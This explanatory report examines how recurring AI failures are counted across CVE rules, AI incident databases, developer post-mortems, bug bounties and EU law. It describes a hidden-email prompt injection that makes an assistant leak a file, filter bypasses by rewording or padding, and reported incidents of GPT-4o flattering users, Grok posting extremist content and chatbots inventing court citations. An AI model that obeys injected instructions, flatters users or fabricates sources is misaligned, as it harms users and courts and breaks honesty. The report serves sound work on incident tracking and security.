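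None of this shows how often the harm recurred. To count recurrences of the first flaw, we would need to know how many attacks succeeded against servers running 2.15.0. Attacks on servers that never received any update don't count, and the Board expected such servers to exist for perhaps a decade or longer. The Board found no authoritative source on exploitation, and many organisations didn't collect the information.

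### How often do security fixes fail?

Estimates of how often security fixes fail range from about 1% to 12%, and much of the difference comes from how researchers look for failures. The lowest figure comes from *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which searched public entries in 17 databases and bug trackers for the words "incomplete" and "incorrect" in connection with Linux. The search, done by August 2022, found 26 cases. More than 2,650 Linux flaws had CVE numbers, so the rate was about 1%.

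In *A large-scale analysis of the effectiveness of publicly reported security patches*, Woo, Choi and Lee (2025) used software to examine the code of 8,100 security patches and check whether developers had later added another patch to complete each one. They found 476 such cases, or 5.9%. For 84.6% of these, the public entry didn't mention the need for a second patch. Someone reading only the entries would therefore have found about 73 cases, a failure rate of 0.9%. This is close to the 1% found by searching for words, although the two studies cover different software.

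The 5.9% is a fairly loose count, because a later patch can complete an earlier one without closing a security hole. Woo and colleagues confirmed that 239 of the 476 patches could cause further security problems without the later addition. A strict count of only those gives 3.0%, which could be too low because some of the other 237 may have posed security risks that weren't confirmed.

The highest figure, which Liu and colleagues quote from earlier research, is that 12% of security fixes are incomplete. It combines about 7% that left part of the flaw open with about 5% that introduced new errors. Only the first group could count as the old failure surviving, so the comparable figure for recurrence is about 7%.

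Liu and colleagues traced the causes of their 26 cases, and this is more useful for judging recurrence than the totals. In each of these four examples, a second CVE number followed the first:

| First and second number | What went wrong | Did the old failure survive a fix that was in place? |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2015-6937, CVE-2015-7990 | developers stopped one way of crashing but missed the underlying timing problem | yes |
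| CVE-2016-7097, CVE-2017-5551 | they fixed several file systems and overlooked another one | no, that file system had no fix |
| CVE-2019-14615, CVE-2020-8832 | they fixed the main version, but one release of Ubuntu never got the patch | no, that release had no fix |
| CVE-2011-1083, CVE-2012-3375 | the patch used up resources and didn't release them | no, the patch created a new failure |

All four are failures of the repair process, and a manager trying to improve that process would want to know about each. Only the first is a recurrence in the sense that the old failure persisted despite a fix that was actually there. The second is arguable, because one could say that the fix covered the whole product but didn't work in one part of it. Counting follow-up entries would give all four the same weight.

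Most of the incomplete fixes took 50 to 200 days to discover. One, in which a developer cleared the wrong variable and left another leaking data, took 1,564 days. Recent fixes tend to look better than old ones because people have had less time to find their flaws.

Liu and colleagues report that incomplete fixes in Linux have declined since 2010 and attribute this to more careful work. That may be right, but their method depends on assigners writing "incomplete" or "incorrect" in the entry, and the rules for these entries changed over that period. They also found entries that used the wrong word. When they searched 1,615 Linux flaws for fixes that developers had applied in one place but forgotten in a similar one, they found two more unrecorded cases.

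The order of CVE numbers can differ from the order of events. When developers fixed CVE-2010-1643, they missed a related function, and the flaw that remained there is CVE-2008-7256, whose number is dated two years earlier. Under the current rules, the year in a number can be when an authority reserved it, when the authority published the entry or when somebody first disclosed the flaw. A study of recurrence should therefore use patch dates to establish the order.

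### AI flaws and AI filters

The CVE Program bars authorities from accepting or refusing a flaw solely because of the type of technology, and its examples include artificial intelligence and machine learning. The 2018 *CVE Counting Rules* made AI systems harder to include because they excluded flaws in services that run only on a company's own computers, as most chatbots do. Such flaws can now get a number, with a tag showing that the product exists only as a hosted service. A rise in AI entries since 2018 would partly reflect this change.

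To get a new CVE number, a returning flaw must still have a security impact. The flaw that let a crafted email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data would qualify because it broke confidentiality, but a chatbot inventing a returns policy would not. Most harms in AI incident databases also lack a security impact, so CVE totals can't show how often they recur.

Filters are a harder case. Companies often respond to an AI failure by adding software that detects and blocks dangerous requests or replies, and people then find wordings that get through. Under rule 4.1.6, being able to bypass an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should usually not count as a vulnerability. The exceptions include a technique that is fundamentally ineffective and a specific flaw in a technique's implementation. Rephrasing a request until an AI filter misses it probably doesn't reveal a specific flaw, but putting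 the request after the first 10,000 characters of a message probably does if the filter reads only that far.

The rule makes sense because spam filters let some spam through every day, and a register with an entry for each missed message would be useless. But the rule doesn't give a failure rate at which a filter becomes "fundamentally ineffective", so the assigner has to decide when that point is reached.

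The 2024 version had a different exception. In the CVE Program's example, a bypass could count if the product explicitly claimed to detect a specific pattern and then failed to. The current examples depend on how the technique works and don't mention the maker's claims. Since both versions offer only examples, an assigner could probably still consider a product's failure to meet such a claim.

Suppose an AI assistant can read a user's email and send files. An attacker hides an instruction in an email, and the assistant sends her a confidential file. The company adds a filter that looks for hidden instructions. A month later another attacker words the instruction differently, and it works again. The company could reasonably record this in any of three ways:

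- It could call the event a bypass of an imperfect filter and record no vulnerability.
- It could say that the filter was an incomplete fix and update the old entry.
- It could say the same and assign a new number.

The first option seems wrong if the assistant still obeys instructions from strangers, because the filter only covered up the flaw. An outsider who sees no new entry can't tell whether the fix worked or the company chose one of the first two options.

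Developers of ordinary software have also used filters as fixes. In 2018, attackers could use specially written links to run commands on computers with programs built on Electron, a tool for making desktop software. Electron's developers added a list of forbidden terms. According to Woo and colleagues, attackers could still get past the list because of how it handled capital letters, so the developers wrote another patch and gave the problem a second number, CVE-2018-1000118. The shop's fix, which depended on the word "refund", failed in much the same way.

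The test of independent fixability also works badly for a trained model. The shop's engineers could add one filter for "refund" and another for "send this back", so the two failures are independently fixable. They could instead retrain the model on the current policy and fix both at once. Failures pass the test if separate repairs are merely possible, and with filters they nearly always are. Taken literally, the test would allow a new number for every wording that gets a wrong answer. An assigner would have to look at the cause of the failures instead, and for a large model the cause may be unknown.

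Shared models create a similar problem. Suppose 40 companies build assistants on one model, and all 40 can be tricked by instructions hidden in a document. If there is no secure way to use the model for this purpose, the rules call for a single number. If there is a secure way that the companies didn't use, or if the assigner isn't sure, each assistant gets its own number. The total is therefore 1 or 40, depending on a technical question that may have no agreed answer. If the model's developer then releases a fix that fails, the register could show one returning flaw or 40.

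AI may also produce more duplicates. Two researchers running similar AI tools on the same code could easily find the same flaw in the same week and report it to different authorities. The August 2026 rules say authorities should take reasonable steps to detect repeated requests, ask people whether they have already applied elsewhere, and coordinate before numbering a flaw that is already public. Asking helps when one person applies twice, but not when two people apply separately without knowing about each other.

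If the second request gets its number after the company has released a fix, you can usually tell from the affected versions whether the fix failed. A report that the flaw exists only in versions from before the fix is a duplicate, while an attack that works on the fixed version shows that at least part of the flaw survived. Hosted AI services often don't show outsiders a version number, so researchers should record the exact date and time of each test, and the company has to match these to its log of changes.

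## When is an AI incident a variant of an earlier one?

The CVE Program gives a software flaw one number, however many times attackers exploit it. The AI Incident Database numbers harmful events, so a single faulty product could need thousands of numbers. In 2022 its editors created the category "variant" for a later event so similar to a recorded incident that they can list it under that incident. They were mainly trying to save work rather than define recurrence, and their definition doesn't address whether anyone fixed the system between the two events.

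### More events than editors can index

*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) uses the example of facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. The database had received at least nine reports about these systems, but the editors hadn't recorded an incident because they knew of no misidentification. If somebody then reported every misidentification, recording each as a separate incident would take editors' time and make more work for the people who investigate and classify incidents. The paper proposed treating the repeats as variants, since they would share a system, its technical failings and the people it harmed. Text and image generators had the same problem on a larger scale, with thousands of harmful outputs that nobody had reported.

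In a blog post that December, McGregor and colleagues wrote that they also wanted large collections of inputs that had led to harm, which developers could turn into safety tests. This may be why a variant, unlike an ordinary incident, doesn't need a news story or other outside report. An engineer can run a submitted prompt through a model whether or not the story that came with it is true. But an unsupported submission is much weaker as evidence that somebody was harmed again.

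### From "same" causes to "substantially similar" ones

The 2022 definition of a variant required the "same causative factors", the same AI systems and similar harms. In version 2 of the editorial guide, dated 1 October 2026, Atherton and McGregor require the same system but only "substantially similar" causes and harms. Their detailed section on variants omits "substantially". The notice on the AI Incident Database's pages, such as the page for *Incident 642*, still describes a variant as having the same causes, harms and system. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), which tests software for matching new reports to old incidents, paraphrases the definition without requiring the same system.

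| Wording | System | Causes | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGregor and colleagues, 2022 | same | same | similar |
| Atherton and McGregor, main definition | same | substantially similar | substantially similar |
| Atherton and McGregor, section on variants | same | similar | similar |
| Notice on incident pages | same | same | same |
| *Automating AI Failure Tracking* | similar characteristics | similar | similar |

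The strictest wording is the one that members of the public see when they consider submitting a variant.

Atherton and McGregor don't explain the change from "same" to "substantially similar" causes, or list it among the revisions in version 2. The most likely reason is that editors compare descriptions of causes, and can almost never show that the causes themselves are the same. Paeth and colleagues, who include McGregor and Atherton, had already warned that some facts about an incident are unknowable. A company's logs may record too little or have been destroyed, and a customer may have altered the system in ways its developer never saw.

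Two incidents can look similar or different depending on how much detail their descriptions include. The imaginary shop's February error and its missing order date had different causes, but a reporter could accurately write that in both cases the chatbot "answered without the information it needed", which would make them look substantially similar. The guide doesn't specify how much detail editors should use when comparing causes.

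### The editors' decision sequence

Atherton and McGregor tell editors to work through five steps when a new source arrives:

1. Search the existing incidents, using likely synonyms as well as names.
2. If the source mainly adds information about a recorded event, attach it to that incident.
3. If it describes a distinct event with the same system, substantially similar causes and a similar harm, consider making it a variant.
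4. If the people involved, system, mechanism, setting or harm differ in a meaningful way, create a new incident, with a link to the old one as a "related incident" where that is useful.
5. If there is no qualifying event, file the source as an "issue", meaning a hazard that hasn't yet caused a known harm, or leave it out.

For example, the AI Incident Database's editors downgraded Incident 21 to an issue because nobody was harmed. It was about chatbots that did badly in a 2016 language contest.

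Editors should usually link two incidents as related, rather than as variants, if the system is unknown in either event or the mechanism differs substantially. This cautious rule avoids false variant links but misses some real ones. A related link can rest only on a shared lawsuit or company, and Atherton and McGregor warn against treating it as proof of a common cause.

Editors may also create a new incident for an event that qualifies as a variant if merging it with the earlier one would hide distinct people, places, official responses or historical importance. They should explain the choice in a note. The exception is sensible for an archive, because a second death should have its own entry. But almost any serious event involves different people in a different place, so editors could nearly always use the exception.

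### Two court filings and a delivery robot

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer used ChatGPT to research a passenger's knee injury claim, and the resulting court filing cited at least six cases that didn't exist. The AI Incident Database lists more than 50 reports of this from 2023 under Incident 541. A lawyer in another airline case, *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines*, was later sanctioned for citation errors that the court traced to ChatGPT. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists that case as Incident 1577, dated January 2025.

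Under the decision sequence, *Amarsingh* is clearly a distinct event, so it can't be added to *Mata* as another report. The named product is the same, and the cause seems similar, since in both cases ChatGPT apparently produced false citations that a lawyer filed without checking them properly. Both cases also burdened the court and the other side. *Amarsingh* would therefore qualify as a variant, but the editors gave it its own number, which they were free to do because the court, the lawyer and the sanctions were all different.

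It is also unclear which incident *Amarsingh* would be a variant of. In Incident 464, dated 30 November 2022, ChatGPT gave users citations and links that didn't exist. Variants are supposed to go under the first similar incident, so *Mata* itself could arguably be a variant of 464, but a dead link is a much smaller harm than a false court filing. Lam (2023), in *ChatGPT Incidents and Issues*, listed the invented citations among early incidents and called them a known limitation. Under the current guide, a wrong answer that nobody relied on is usually only an issue, so 464 might not qualify as an incident today.

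The second filing is an emergency bankruptcy motion filed by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell on 9 April 2026. The motion contained AI-generated errors, according to the incident's title, which doesn't include the tool's name. When the tool is undisclosed, editors should link the incident as related rather than label it a variant. Atherton and McGregor also forbid them to guess the developer from a firm's clients or from which products are most popular. This rule may miss a real repetition, since the firm may well have used the same product as an earlier offender, but guessing would probably lead editors to wrongly attribute many incidents to ChatGPT.

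In the third record, a Serve Robotics delivery robot crashed into a Chicago bus shelter on 22 March 2026, reportedly because it failed to detect the glass. Two days later, a robot from another company, Coco, also crashed into a Chicago bus shelter. The harms are nearly identical, but the systems are different, and the title of the Coco record gives no cause. The editors gave each crash its own incident number, as the sequence requires.

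A different mechanism can mean that an incident is not a variant of an earlier one, even when the harm is almost the same. In *United States v. Farris*, the tool that reportedly produced false quotations was Westlaw CoCounsel, a legal research product. Such products often retrieve real documents before they answer, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which legal tools of this kind still gave invented material 17% to 33% of the time. A tool that misquotes a document it has retrieved causes much the same problem for a judge as a chatbot that makes up a case, but engineers would fix the two failures in different parts of the system.

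### One failure or two thousand?

The best-known count of these filings comes from the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, who lists court decisions that found or implied that somebody had relied on AI-invented material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the total as 712 in December 2025. Vaquill (2026), a legal technology company, reported that it had reached 1,398 by May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States.

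The tool is usually a mystery. Of the 50 decisions that Charlotin lists from 22 April to 6 May 2026, 46 have "Implied" or "Unidentified" in the column for the AI tool. One of the other four says "Claude or ChatGPT", and another names only the company LexisNexis. Under the guide's rule on unknown systems, at least 46 of these decisions would therefore be poor candidates for variants. The same 50 decisions give very different totals depending on the unit:

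| What one counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Fabricated cases, documents and other sources | just over 100 |
| Court decisions | 50 |
| Decisions that name a tool or its maker | 4 |
| Failures, if "AI invents legal sources" is one failure | 1 |

The AI Incident Database uses another unit, the incident its editors choose to record. Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 lists nine legal cases involving false citations or quotations under separate incident numbers, and only three of their titles name a tool. Some of the nine are older cases that the editors had only just added.

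The two lists can also date the same event differently. In an Indian case, *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank*, a tribunal allegedly relied on precedents that don't exist. The AI Incident Database gives the date of the event under its rules, August 2024, while Charlotin gives the date of a Supreme Court decision, May 2026. If the tool's maker had installed a fix in 2025, the event would fall before the fix in one database and after it in the other.

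### How often do editors use variants?

There seems to be no published count of variants in the AI Incident Database, but the available records suggest that editors rarely use the category. Incident 642, in which ChatGPT produced nonsense for many users in February 2024, lists no variants. An older copy of the page for *Mata* lists none either, even though few incidents seem to have been followed by as many similar ones.

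Under the scheme that McGregor and colleagues planned in 2022, the third variant of *Mata* would have had an identifier like AIID:541.3. The 2026 roundups use only whole-number identifiers. The editors created 365 of these identifiers from November 2025 to July 2026. They created 108 in the first three months, according to Atherton, then 109 and 148 in the next two periods.

The guide's layout may discourage editors from recording variants. For ordinary submissions, editors follow a short workflow that ends in attaching the source to an existing incident, creating a new one, or asking for a review. Variants come up only in a warning to consult the full guide when a case is unclear. A hurried editor who sees a second, distinct failure of the same chatbot would naturally create a new incident.

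Editors can also group many similar events into one incident, as they did with more than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated moderation system reportedly banned by mistake. Another incident covers Waymo robotaxis that entered closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California. The AI Incident Database has one incident for OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users may show signs of a manic or psychotic crisis every week, though other incidents describe the death of one person.

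A repeated failure can appear as several incidents, as variants of one incident, or as a single incident with no visible repeats. When the repeats share one record, they also share one incident date, so readers can't tell from the date which repeats came after a fix.

### Variants as a measure of recurrence

The imaginary shop shows how far variants and recurrences can differ. Suppose that somebody submits all of its cases to the database, and that the first February customer becomes the original incident. The newspaper story would join that incident as a report. The other cases might be recorded as follows:

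| Event | Likely record | Recurrence after the fix? |
|---|---|---|
| The other two February customers | two variants | no |
| Late complaint about 20 February | variant | no |
| "Send this back" | variant | yes |
| Missing order date | related incident | no |
| Telephone assistant | related incident | no, it never had the fix |
| Complaint without logs | related incident, or unresolved | unknown |

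Only one of the four variants is a known recurrence. The other three happened before the engineers had fixed anything, so counting them as recurrences would be wrong, even though the editors correctly classified them as variants under their definition.

A researcher could remove those errors by keeping only the variants that came after a fix. The database can hold some of the necessary information, because editors can record a company's response to an incident, including a model update. But many failures have no single fix with a date. OpenAI warned from the start that ChatGPT could give incorrect information. Before *Amarsingh*, nobody claimed to have stopped it from inventing citations, so the case is a repetition but doesn't show that a fix failed.

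For court filings, the fix may target the lawyers. UNC Law Library mentions a change to one state's court rules that requires filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist. A judge in Maine ordered a firm to adopt new procedures, according to Charlotin's list. If that firm cites another invented case in a filing, its procedures have failed, whichever chatbot it used. A false citation that a lawyer catches in a private draft normally isn't an incident, so better checking can reduce the number of incidents even if the chatbot fails as often as before.

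Whether an incident is a variant depends partly on what counts as the "system", which Atherton and McGregor define broadly enough to include human operators and office workflows. The guide allows two readings of *Mata*. If the system was ChatGPT, another firm's mistake with ChatGPT could be a variant. If the system was the first firm's whole drafting process, another firm's mistake can't be a variant because it involves a different system.

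The system can also change while keeping the same name. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to assume that a product named in 2022 is technically identical to one with the same name in 2026. OpenAI has replaced the models behind ChatGPT several times in that period. Paeth and colleagues point out that even one long-running incident may involve several versions, each with its own causes of failure.

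Recurrence is especially hard to judge because many fixes alter the system. Suppose a company responds to a harm by replacing its chatbot's model, and the new model causes the same harm in the same way. If "the same system" means the same model, the later event can't be a variant, and no one could ever show that this kind of fix had failed. If it means the same product name, editors can link the two events, but they may also link failures that share only a brand. The product name is the better starting point for studying fixes, as long as the records also give the version and somebody compares the causes separately.

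People outside the company that runs an AI system usually can't compare the causes of two incidents. If ChatGPT started producing nonsense again, outsiders couldn't tell whether the bug behind Incident 642 had returned.

The database hosts a classification scheme called Goals, Methods, and Failures that could help. Its annotators mark each technical cause as known or potential and keep the report passages that support their choice. Two incidents with the same known cause would be much better evidence of a shared failure mode than two similar news stories. But when Paeth and colleagues wrote, the scheme covered only 188 incidents, about a quarter of the database. If the annotators had chosen those incidents at random, the chance that they covered both incidents in a given pair would be only about 6%.

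### Allegations and counts

An incident in the database is an alleged harm or near harm. The editors don't investigate whether each claim is true, and they use words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly" in titles to make this clear. McGregor and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the choice between an incident and an issue depends mostly on what someone alleges. They wanted people to use the database to sort out such questions, and they needed definitions that would work with incomplete reports. Paeth and colleagues add that aviation and cybersecurity have collected incident reports for years despite similar uncertainty.

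I don't think the editors should wait for proof, because a lawsuit can take years and many end in a settlement in which the defendant admits no fault.

A link between two incidents depends on both accounts of the cause being correct. If each account has an 80% chance of being correct, and the errors are independent, the chance that both are correct is 64%.

Atherton and McGregor also warn against presenting incident counts as safety rates without a sound figure for exposure. Wealthy countries, famous companies and stories in English are likely to be overrepresented. A company's total can also change when editors merge two entries for the same organisation.

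The number of incidents in the database depends heavily on where its editors look. Kosovo accounts for at least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026. Atherton explains that reports of AI-generated media around the country's election prompted a search of local coverage, which then worked backwards in time. The cluster is therefore weak evidence that Kosovo has more of these incidents than its neighbours. Similarly, the growth in Charlotin's total is weak evidence that AI tools got worse. The total tripled in under ten months, but more people may have been using AI to write filings, and judges may have become better at spotting the results.

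### How the OECD's monitor groups repeats

The OECD's monitor has no equivalent of a variant. It handles repeats the same way as duplicate reports, by comparing summaries. The published method sets no conditions about the system, the cause or whether there was a fix between the incidents.

Similar wording in incident reports is a poor guide to whether the incidents had similar causes. The AI Incident Database lists textually similar incidents, and for ChatGPT's nonsense bug it suggests a case where software labelled images of Black people as gorillas. Readers can flag unrelated suggestions, and editors don't treat the list as a finding. The OECD's monitor uses this kind of comparison to help determine what becomes an entry.

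One problem is that two of the OECD's entries from 2026 appear to include the same death. *California Teen Dies After ChatGPT Provides Drug Advice* (2026), from January, concerns an 18-year-old who died of an overdose after ChatGPT gave the teenager advice on dosages. *ChatGPT Implicated in Multiple Fatal Incidents* (2026), from May, also covers a woman in South Korea who poisoned two men after asking ChatGPT about drug interactions, and a student in Florida who used ChatGPT to plan a shooting.

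Someone checking whether the January failure had recurred could find the May entry and conclude that ChatGPT's drug advice had killed another Californian, when that entry is probably a second record of the same death. The California case has one entry too many, while the South Korean and Florida cases share an entry when each should have its own. The OECD's monitor listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in September 2026. Because the list contains both kinds of error, it is hard to tell whether that total is too high or too low.

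## How do AI developers and reporting laws treat a failure that returns?

An AI developer is usually better placed than an incident database to judge whether a failure has come back, because it has the logs. But developers don't seem to publish rules for deciding this, so readers have to infer them from published post-mortems, test results and the terms on which developers pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Most reporting laws don't set such rules either, though the EU's law on medical devices comes close.

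### When did OpenAI fix its flattering model?

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually detailed post-mortem of the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April. Late on 27 April, it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On 28 April, it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

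The fix therefore didn't take effect at a single moment. A user who got fawning advice on Monday afternoon may have been talking to the faulty model with its amended prompt or already to the old model, and only OpenAI's logs could show which. If it was the faulty model, the stopgap had failed, but if it was the old one, the flattery had nothing to do with the update.

One of the changes OpenAI suspected was a new reward signal in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. According to the post-mortem, none of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the automated tests and a small trial with users had gone well.

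Restoring the old model removed the faulty one but didn't change how OpenAI would build the next. To address that, the company promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good. If a later model flattered people because of a different reward signal, the technical cause would be new, but the launch checks would have failed to stop a sycophantic model from launching. Whether that counts as a recurrence depends on whether one is judging the rollback or the launch checks.

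OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, from August 2025, reports later tests for sycophancy. On one test where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, a fall of 64%. In a preliminary check of real ChatGPT replies, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The comparison is with a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had kept in service. The card gives no score for the version OpenAI withdrew in April, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the April problem the rollback removed.

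They show that the model people used after the rollback still flattered them to some degree. Other companies' models did too. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Sycophancy never went away, so someone has to set a level that counts as a failure before anyone can say whether it "returned". OpenAI hasn't said what level would block a launch.

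### Did the same thing happen to Grok twice?

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. In the early hours of 14 May 2025 it began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports xAI's explanation that an unauthorised change to the system prompt had made Grok give a specific response on a political topic. xAI also said that somebody had circumvented its existing review of prompt changes, according to the statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

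xAI reversed the change and promised extra checks to stop employees from altering the prompt without review. It also published Grok's prompts and promised a team that would monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed an update to code that runs upstream of the chatbot. *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (KOST 103.5, 2025) quotes xAI's statement, which said the update was active for 16 hours and contained outdated code that made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre adds that Grok had received instructions by mistake, including one that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". xAI said it had removed the code and refactored the whole system.

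Anyone who counts by a harm category such as "Grok posts racist material" will call July a recurrence. A narrower category would separate false claims about South Africa from praise of Hitler. July may also have a closer precedent, because Grok questioned the Holocaust death toll at around the time of the May incident. When The Decoder (2025) reported this, xAI hadn't clarified whether the unauthorised prompt change was responsible. If it was, the Holocaust comments belong to the May failure; otherwise, Grok had an antisemitic failure with an unknown cause two months before July.

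Judged by technical cause, the July failure looks new, because it came from a faulty update and the May failure came from an edited prompt. But an engineer could also describe both causes more generally, as Grok receiving instructions it should never have had, and then they match. xAI stressed that the July problem was "independent of the underlying language model", and the same seems to have been true in May.

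A competing explanation for the July failure is that xAI had changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). If that instruction contributed, a decision, rather than an accident, was part of the cause. xAI could test this by replaying the July posts with each instruction removed in turn. Outsiders can read the published prompt but not the rest of the model's input.

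The question about change control is more useful, because the May safeguards were meant to improve it. xAI had promised that nobody would change the prompt without review. Its July explanation, as quoted in these reports, doesn't say whether anyone reviewed the faulty update:

| What happened in July | What it means for the May fix |
|---|---|
| The update skipped review | the May failure came back |
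| Reviewers approved it without noticing the outdated code | the review existed but was too weak |
| The review covered prompts and not upstream code | the fix was too narrow |

Only the first would be a recurrence under a strict standard, but a manager would want to know about all three. The monitoring team is easier to judge. xAI had promised the team so that the company could respond faster when other measures failed, and 16 hours is a slow response to a chatbot publicly praising Hitler.

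The February and May incidents match more closely than the May and July ones. The Decoder notes that xAI blamed an unauthorised prompt change for the February 2025 incident, as it did for the one in May. May would count as a recurrence only if xAI had fixed its review process between the two incidents; restoring the old prompt would not be enough. In its May statement, xAI mentioned an existing review process but did not say whether it dated from before February.

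In January 2026, after Grok had produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people, X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing photographs to put people in revealing clothing. Reuters reported in February that the public account had largely stopped producing sexualised images, but that the Grok chatbot still sexualised photographs that reporters uploaded of themselves and their colleagues. The harm and the brand were the same, but if the measures covered only the public account, then the chatbot, like the imaginary shop's telephone assistant, had the same failure but never received the fix.

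### What bounty programmes pay for

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reporting flaws, so it needs a rule for duplicates. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, whose terms last changed on 20 November 2026, reward the first eligible report of an issue. A later report of the same issue may earn something extra only for information Microsoft didn't already have. The eligibility criteria exclude flaws Microsoft already knows about, but according to the FAQ, the first outside report of such a flaw can still earn a reward if Microsoft hasn't released a fix.

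Microsoft also has a category called "variant", which is largely unrelated to variants in the AI Incident Database. It covers one vulnerability that appears in several products or endpoints and needs a separate fix in each. Microsoft pays at most ten awards for such a case. The need for separate fixes also matters in the CVE rules, but Microsoft uses it to decide how much to pay.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* requires a flaw to be reproducible on the latest, fully patched version. An attack that defeats an earlier fix would meet that requirement, but the programme typically doesn't pay for patterns of flaw while Microsoft is still investigating broad mitigations for them. If the company has blocked one wording of a hidden instruction and is working on a general defence, someone who finds a second wording that works may not be paid. The published rules don't specify whether a way around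 an earlier fix counts as a new flaw, and Microsoft keeps sole discretion over rewards.

OpenAI ties some of its bounties to particular models. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, meaning one prompt that gets the model to answer all five of the programme's forbidden biology questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and raised the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6. If a prompt that beat GPT-5.5 also works on GPT-5.6, the failure has survived an update, but the announcements don't make clear whether the person who found it would be paid again.

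| Company | Second report of the same issue | Attack that defeats an earlier fix |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | possible payment for new information | no stated rule, but it must work on the latest version |
| OpenAI, biology programme | full reward for the first universal jailbreak only | no stated rule, but rewards are set for named models |
| Google, 2023 rules | no reward for issues it already knows about | depends on whether Google already knew the fix was incomplete |

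The last row comes from Google (2023). Google has since set up a separate reward programme for AI flaws that pays up to $20,000 for attacks on its flagship products, according to SecurityWeek.

Bounties also leave out failures that happen only occasionally. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which covers abuse and safety problems that aren't ordinary security flaws, pays up to $7,500 for serious issues that researchers can reproduce consistently. For attacks on AI agents, the company expects the behaviour to occur about half the time, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Safety Bug Bounty to Catch AI Abuse*. If a fix cuts an attack's success rate from 60% to 10%, the attack falls below that threshold, but an attacker who tries it 20 times still has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

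Many of the AI harms that reach the news fall outside companies' systems for reporting vulnerabilities. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no channel for such reports. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) was in scope 90% of the time and prompt injection 71%, but jailbreaking only 27% and hallucination 17%. The paper also compared the policies with 320 public incidents. Most of the incidents concerned harmful content, while the policies concentrated on technical attacks. At most companies, neither Grok's July posts nor GPT-4o's flattery would have been in scope.

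Such failures would not get a public CVE number either. OpenAI can issue CVE numbers for its own products, but its policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour (OpenAI, 2025). It also generally excludes flaws on its own servers, although the CVE Program allows numbers for hosted services. If a jailbreak returns after a fix, the CVE list will probably include neither the original nor its return.

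### A standard form for AI flaws

In March 2025 Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard report for AI flaws, legal protection for researchers, and a way to send one report to every company affected. Their paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, borrowed much of this from software security. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have since turned the proposal into a working online form, described in *FLARE-AI*, after studying 12 existing reporting systems and consulting 49 experts. Several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to the form, but there is no evidence yet on whether it increases reporting or speeds up fixes.

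Recurrences are hard to spot partly because existing report forms collect too little detail. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, where the user was and how the user reached the model, for example through a website or another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave a blank box, and only two asked whether anyone had already made the flaw public. The researchers also found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect both.

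FLARE-AI's form has space for steps to reproduce the flaw and for a session identifier, which lets the developer find the right log. Each report also has its own identifier, so duplicates could be detected if every recipient kept that identifier.

Security researchers warned that reports with slightly different prompts could overwhelm the system, and suggested software that matches reports by meaning. That would help with the volume, but it could also merge a report of a successful attack on a repaired model with the original report. Longpre and colleagues' list of fields doesn't include one for an earlier fix that failed to stop the flaw. It would be easy to add fields for the earlier report's number and the date of its fix, which reporters could leave blank if they didn't know the answers. FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports, so the organisations that receive them would have to link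 them.

### What triggers a report by law

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The report is normally due at the latest 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Requiring only a reasonable likelihood is sensible because proof could take months. But the threshold concerns the link between the system and the harm, and the provider doesn't have to determine whether an earlier incident had the same cause.

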